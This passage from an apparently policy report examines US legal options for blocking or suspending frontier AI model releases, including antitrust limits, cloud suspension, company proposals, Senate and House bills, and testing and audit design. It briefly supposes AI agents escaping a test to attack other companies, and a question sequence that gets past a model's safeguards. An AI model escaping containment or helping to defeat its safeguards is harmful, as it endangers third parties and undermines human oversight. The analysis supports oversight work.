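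The subscribers will struggle to win on public statements alone. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Several executives can favour a slowdown without having agreed on one. The subscribers must also show that the agreement harmed them, for example because they paid more or got a worse product.

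A formal agreement among developers to pause would be much easier to attack under antitrust law, and good intentions might not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a pause on the grounds that racing is dangerous.

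Agreeing on safety standards is usually lawful, but companies can abuse the process. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court allowed a plastics manufacturer's antitrust claim against them. Established AI developers could similarly write a standard that a new competitor or a publisher of open models could not meet. An AI industry body would face less legal risk if independent experts made and explained its decisions, and companies could appeal them.

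The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker than an exemption and less likely to protect a cartel. Regulators could explain, for instance, that developers may tell each other about a way around their safeguards but should not discuss prices or release dates.

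A Justice Department promise not to sue over a joint pause wouldn't bind private plaintiffs. Subscribers could still sue, and a successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times its losses. Only Congress could fully remove that risk, and it has done something similar for cybersecurity. In 2014 the antitrust agencies issued guidance that companies could generally share information about cyber threats, and the following year Congress passed an exemption limited to that purpose. Guidance is probably enough for the information the Frontier Model Forum shares now, but it would be a weak basis for a body that could tell a member not to release a model.

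A mutual insurer might have more freedom. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 largely exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, so members could probably agree on premiums and conditions of cover. The exemption does not extend to boycotts, and a developer that lost its cover would surely claim that its rivals had organised a boycott.

### Could a supplier or customer suspend a developer?

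Most developers rent at least some of their computing power, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer faster than any regulator. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement lets Amazon suspend an account immediately on notice if the customer's use of the service poses a security risk to Amazon or anyone else. A developer whose agents escaped from a test and attacked other companies from Amazon's computers would plainly meet that condition. But the largest developers negotiate their own contracts, which may protect them better against suspension.

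In January 2021 Amazon used its contractual powers to suspend the social network Parler, citing violent posts that Parler had failed to remove, and the site went offline. Parler sued, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. The case shows that a supplier can impose a suspension within days and keep it in place during a lawsuit.

Amazon would have much more to lose by suspending Anthropic. It has invested in the company, which has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic also reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so it could move some work elsewhere if one supplier cut it off. When Amazon was worried about Fable 5 in June, it went to the government. If a supplier also sells its own models, a suspension could also look like an attack on a competitor. Google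 runs its models on its own computers, so no outside cloud provider could shut them down.

Customers have less power, since each can usually end only its own use of a model. A very large customer can still cause serious financial harm by leaving. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The move followed a dispute between the two over military uses, so here the customer was punishing a developer for keeping its restrictions.

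## Proposals for a legal power to stop a release

No American statute was written to stop the release of a dangerous AI model, and in 2026 both developers and members of Congress proposed ways to fill the gap. The proposals differ most in what happens after a model does badly in a test. Anthropic's proposal would let the government ask a court to restrict the model, while OpenAI's would let the developer decide whether to restrict it. Two Senate bills would fine a developer for avoiding government testing but would not stop it from releasing a model that tested badly. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

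### Anthropic's proposal

Dario Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department restricted his company's models. It called for frontier models to go through technical testing and audits, as aircraft do. The proposal would let the government block or reverse a release if a third-party assessment found the model unacceptably risky. This power would cover only the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

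The details are in the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of options for enforcement. In the main one, a government agency could act in any of four situations:

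- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

An agency could prove most of these from documents and dates. Anthropic doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as "significant", but its wording, read literally, would require the agency to show only that the evaluator had found such a risk, not that the evaluator was right. The developer could contest the finding in court, and Anthropic suggests a fast-track review.

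The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also suggests that lawmakers could restrain the agency by making it sue for these measures instead of imposing them itself. It could still impose temporary restrictions for imminent dangers, but these would lapse unless a court upheld them. Lawmakers could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. That would make abuse harder, but the agency might then have to wait for an evaluator to agree even when it had intelligence showing that terrorists were using a model.

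Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests a stricter system than the one in Anthropic's framework. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but the framework doesn't require anyone's approval before a release. The outside evaluator reviews a risk report that the developer publishes at least every six months, so a new model could be in use for months before the evaluator's conclusions gave the agency a reason to act.

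### What Congress has considered

On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require safety reviews. He sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). There was no recorded vote, so the defeat doesn't show how many other senators opposed the bill. Warner promised to keep pushing for it.

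A separate bill that Warner introduced in July, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Early access is voluntary under Trump's June executive order, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The bill would make it mandatory, but developers could ignore the security guidance that the NSA then offered.

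A developer that skipped this step would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. Before starting a case, the attorney general would have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. This power could take a model off the market, but it applies only to developers that avoid the review. A developer that gave the NSA its 21 days could still release its model, even after learning that it was dangerous. The minimum fine is only about 0.3 percent of OpenAI's reported daily revenue in 2025, though the bill sets no maximum.

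Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and weights when asked, but the bill sets no passing mark for the tests. It would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model without complying and fine them at least $1 million for each day of violation.

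There were two "kill switch" proposals. One was Senator John Kennedy's bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The other, a House bill unveiled in July after the attack on Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators expected no movement on that bill or on Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026).

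The most serious attempt to create a power to block releases may have been a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month.

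Anthropic reportedly helped to hold up one agreement. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, summarising a Punchbowl report, says the company objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek or impose injunctions, and wanted developers to disclose risks publicly. The objection is compatible with Anthropic's framework, which favours a narrow power that courts supervise. But it shows that a company can support a power to block models in principle and still oppose the version Congress is close to proposing.

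### OpenAI's testing gate

OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June. It would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) analysed the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She concluded that the requirement was largely advisory, because CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release.

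A developer that rejected CAISI's recommendations would have to publish the findings and explain its response. It might also be liable if the model later caused severe harm. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because liability can't undo a biological attack and publication doesn't stop the release.

OpenAI also wants a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because it ran out of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. The protection would be weakest when CAISI had the most models to test. Khan instead suggests a limited extension, such as 15 more days after a 30-day deadline. That would prevent an endless delay without treating an unfinished test as a pass.

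The blueprint also depends on tests that don't exist yet. Khan points out that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", and that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself. CAISI would develop those measurements with the companies it was evaluating. If Congress overrode state laws before the federal tests were ready, developers could for a time face neither state requirements nor federal testing.

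| | Anthropic's framework | Warner's July bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | Release without 21 days' NSA access | Failure to take part in testing | Planned release of a highly capable model |
| Assessor | Independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | NSA | Department of Energy | CAISI |
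| What the government must show | One of four listed violations | The developer did not give access | The developer did not take part | Nothing, as it cannot block |
| Sanction | Fines, a ban on further releases, limits on current models | At least $100,000 a day | Ban on deployment and at least $1 million a day | Published findings, possible liability for harm |
| Appeal | Fast-track court review | Seven days to comply, then the courts | The courts | No block to appeal |
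| Status | Company proposal | Introduced July 2026 | Introduced 2025, no vote | Company proposal |

### Permission before release or an order afterwards

A government can require developers to get permission before releasing a model, as it does for nuclear reactors, or it can let them release the model and order them to stop if something is wrong. Only the second approach leaves the model available while the evidence is unclear.

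Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and expects it to earn $5 million a day. A particular sequence of questions gets past the safeguards and gives a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, but the company's own tests find nothing alarming.

Under a licensing system with a 60-day review, the regulator's testers might find the weakness in April. The developer fixes it, the testers check again, and the model goes on sale on 15 May. The delay costs the developer up to $375 million in revenue, but the public never has access to the dangerous version. If the testers miss the weakness, the model goes on sale on 30 April with the government's approval, and customers may trust it more than they should.

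If the law provides only for stop orders, the model goes on sale on 1 March. An outside researcher reports the weakness on 20 March, government testers confirm it ten days later, and a judge orders the model offline on 2 April. By then, the model has been available for 32 days and the developer has earned about $160 million. Anyone who got instructions for a weapon from the model during that time still has them after the order.

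If the same model is harmless, the developer still loses 60 days of sales under licensing, and more if the testers raise a false alarm. Under a stop-order power, it loses nothing unless someone wrongly reports a danger, and the government would then have to persuade a judge to stop the release.

False alarms could be common even with good tests. If developers submit 20 models in a year and two are dangerous, tests that catch 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fail 10 percent of safe ones will stop, on average, 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones. More than half of the blocked models would be safe. That may be worthwhile when a dangerous model that passes could kill thousands of people, but a regulator would find it hard to defend to the companies it had wrongly delayed.

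Aviation regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft and can ground one already in service. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 and grounded it in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Certification had missed a fatal flaw, so the FAA needed the separate power to stop flights. AI regulators would need both powers too. Prior permission is most valuable for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody can recall published weights. For a hosted model with modest new abilities, a fast stop order may be enough.

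Both powers would also need to cover internal tests, like the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, asking for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment (text published by ARI, 2026).

### Would a halt hand the lead to China?

The United States could lose its lead if a law stopped American models while Chinese developers carried on. Warner rejects this as a reason to do nothing, and argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country can improve AI safety without losing the race. His argument is strong for his own July bill, because a 21-day review takes up only a small part of a lead measured in months. It would be weaker for a licensing system that took a year, because downloadable models could catch up in that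 time.

Blocking a release also doesn't have to stop research. The developer could keep improving the model and its safeguards, and rivals could not copy the model's abilities by questioning it without access to it. A halt that also covered internal work would reduce the risk of theft and accidents, but it would hurt the country's lead much more than blocking a release alone.

### Who would do the testing?

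Few people can test a frontier model well, and most of them work for developers. Khan estimates that a House draft from June implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks this budget would be more of a problem for salaries and secure facilities than for computing costs. Special hiring rules could help the government recruit faster, but they wouldn't raise its pay to the level of AI companies. Evaluators who hope to return to the industry might also be reluctant to offend it.

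Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough that government staff could assess them directly, without a new industry of private assessors. Government assessors would also have easier access to the classified intelligence that some tests need. She accepts that a mix of government and private assessors might be necessary if developers released many more versions. Her argument is convincing for the next few years, provided Congress funds CAISI before making its tests compulsory.

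A complicated system could also protect large companies from competition. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, accuses Amodei of this and compares his plan to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps out generic rivals. Anthropic's size thresholds answer much of the charge because they exempt small developers, but they don't help a company about to cross the threshold or a publisher of open models that can't promise to withdraw them. Khan warns that testing costs could make it more expensive to start developing frontier models.

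### Could a president use the power against opponents?

The Commerce Department's June order made this a practical concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts that the government must be able to block models in extraordinary cases. But its president, Brad Carson, said the order did not follow a consistent process "without favor", according to ARI's *Trump admin blocks Anthropic’s latest AI model*. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) saw the order as an arbitrary use of power that strengthened the case for Congress to legislate.

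A new statute could be safer than the existing arrangement, because the government has already shown it can take a model offline without one. Anthropic's proposed limits address the main faults of the June order by requiring the agency to identify a listed violation, treat equally capable models alike and defend its decision before a judge. Congress would also have to stop officials from bypassing those limits by using export controls when the new law gave them no grounds to act.

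The limits would do less to prevent favouritism towards a friendly company. An agency could ignore a bad evaluation of one developer's model and sue another developer over a similar result. American courts rarely force an agency to bring a case. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that this decision is generally up to the agency, unless Congress has given it guidelines to follow. A law could require the agency to act within a fixed time after an evaluator finds a significant risk, or to publish its reasons for not acting.

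### Tests that miss the danger

A model can pass a test because the testers didn't find the right questions or had too little time. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI director, warned that testing at release would be under pressure to finish quickly. She noted that a model could also be misused inside the company or leak to adversaries before release. She preferred regular assessments of the most capable models within each company, perhaps every quarter.

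Quarterly assessments would separate testing from the launch date, so a delay in testing would not automatically cost the developer sales. They would also cover models that the company had no plans to release. But a company could train and widely use a new model in the three months between assessments. Congress could also require developers to notify the assessors when a new model was clearly more capable than the last one they had examined.

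Imperfect tests can still support a legal power to stop a release if the law doesn't rely on them alone. Anthropic's framework lets the agency act when an evaluator had too little time or access, without proving that the model is dangerous. This helps when a developer obstructs a test, but a test can also miss a danger when everyone follows the rules, so the agency would also need the power to act on incidents after release.

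### Audits and assessors inside the company

An enforcer has to know about a breach to stop it. The outside evaluator in Anthropic's framework would see the unredacted risk report, question the company and have access to its most capable models. It could publish its disagreements with the company's conclusions, as long as it protected confidential information. Unlike an unfavorable audit under the White House accord, a finding of significant risk by the evaluator would give a government agency grounds to act.

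That would also give developers a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. An industry-wide fund could pay them, so that an evaluator's income would not depend on pleasing the company it examines.

Under the FRONTIER Act (2026), a House bill from July, licensed independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks and practices are adequate. Illinois requires auditors to check only whether a developer has followed its framework. Judging adequacy is harder, but it would identify a developer that follows a weak framework. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that three of the four kinds of incident require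 no actual harm. Congress's audit office would check each year whether the assessors remained independent of the industry. The commentary nevertheless finds that the government could see much more than it could act on.

An embedded assessor, who works inside the company all year, would be better placed than a visiting auditor to catch a breach that happens between audits. Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to pause a test within 30 minutes of a serious security alert. A visiting auditor might see a summary of the alerts six months later. An embedded assessor with direct access to the logs could notice the same day that a team had ignored an alert, and report it to an agency that could seek an emergency order.

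Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's blueprint would station assessors permanently in a company, though OpenAI supports periodic assessments of internal monitoring and of highly capable models used internally. Permanent access would raise the risk of leaks, so the assessors would need security as strict as the developer's. They might also come to share the views of the people they worked with. Rotating assessors between companies would make this less likely, but each new assessor would need time to learn how the company worked.

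Embedded assessors at an AI developer would also need an outside employer and a legal right to report directly to the enforcer. Otherwise the developer could learn of a breach from its own assessor and keep it secret. The FAA let Boeing employees do part of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and investigators later found that some of them had faced pressure from the company.
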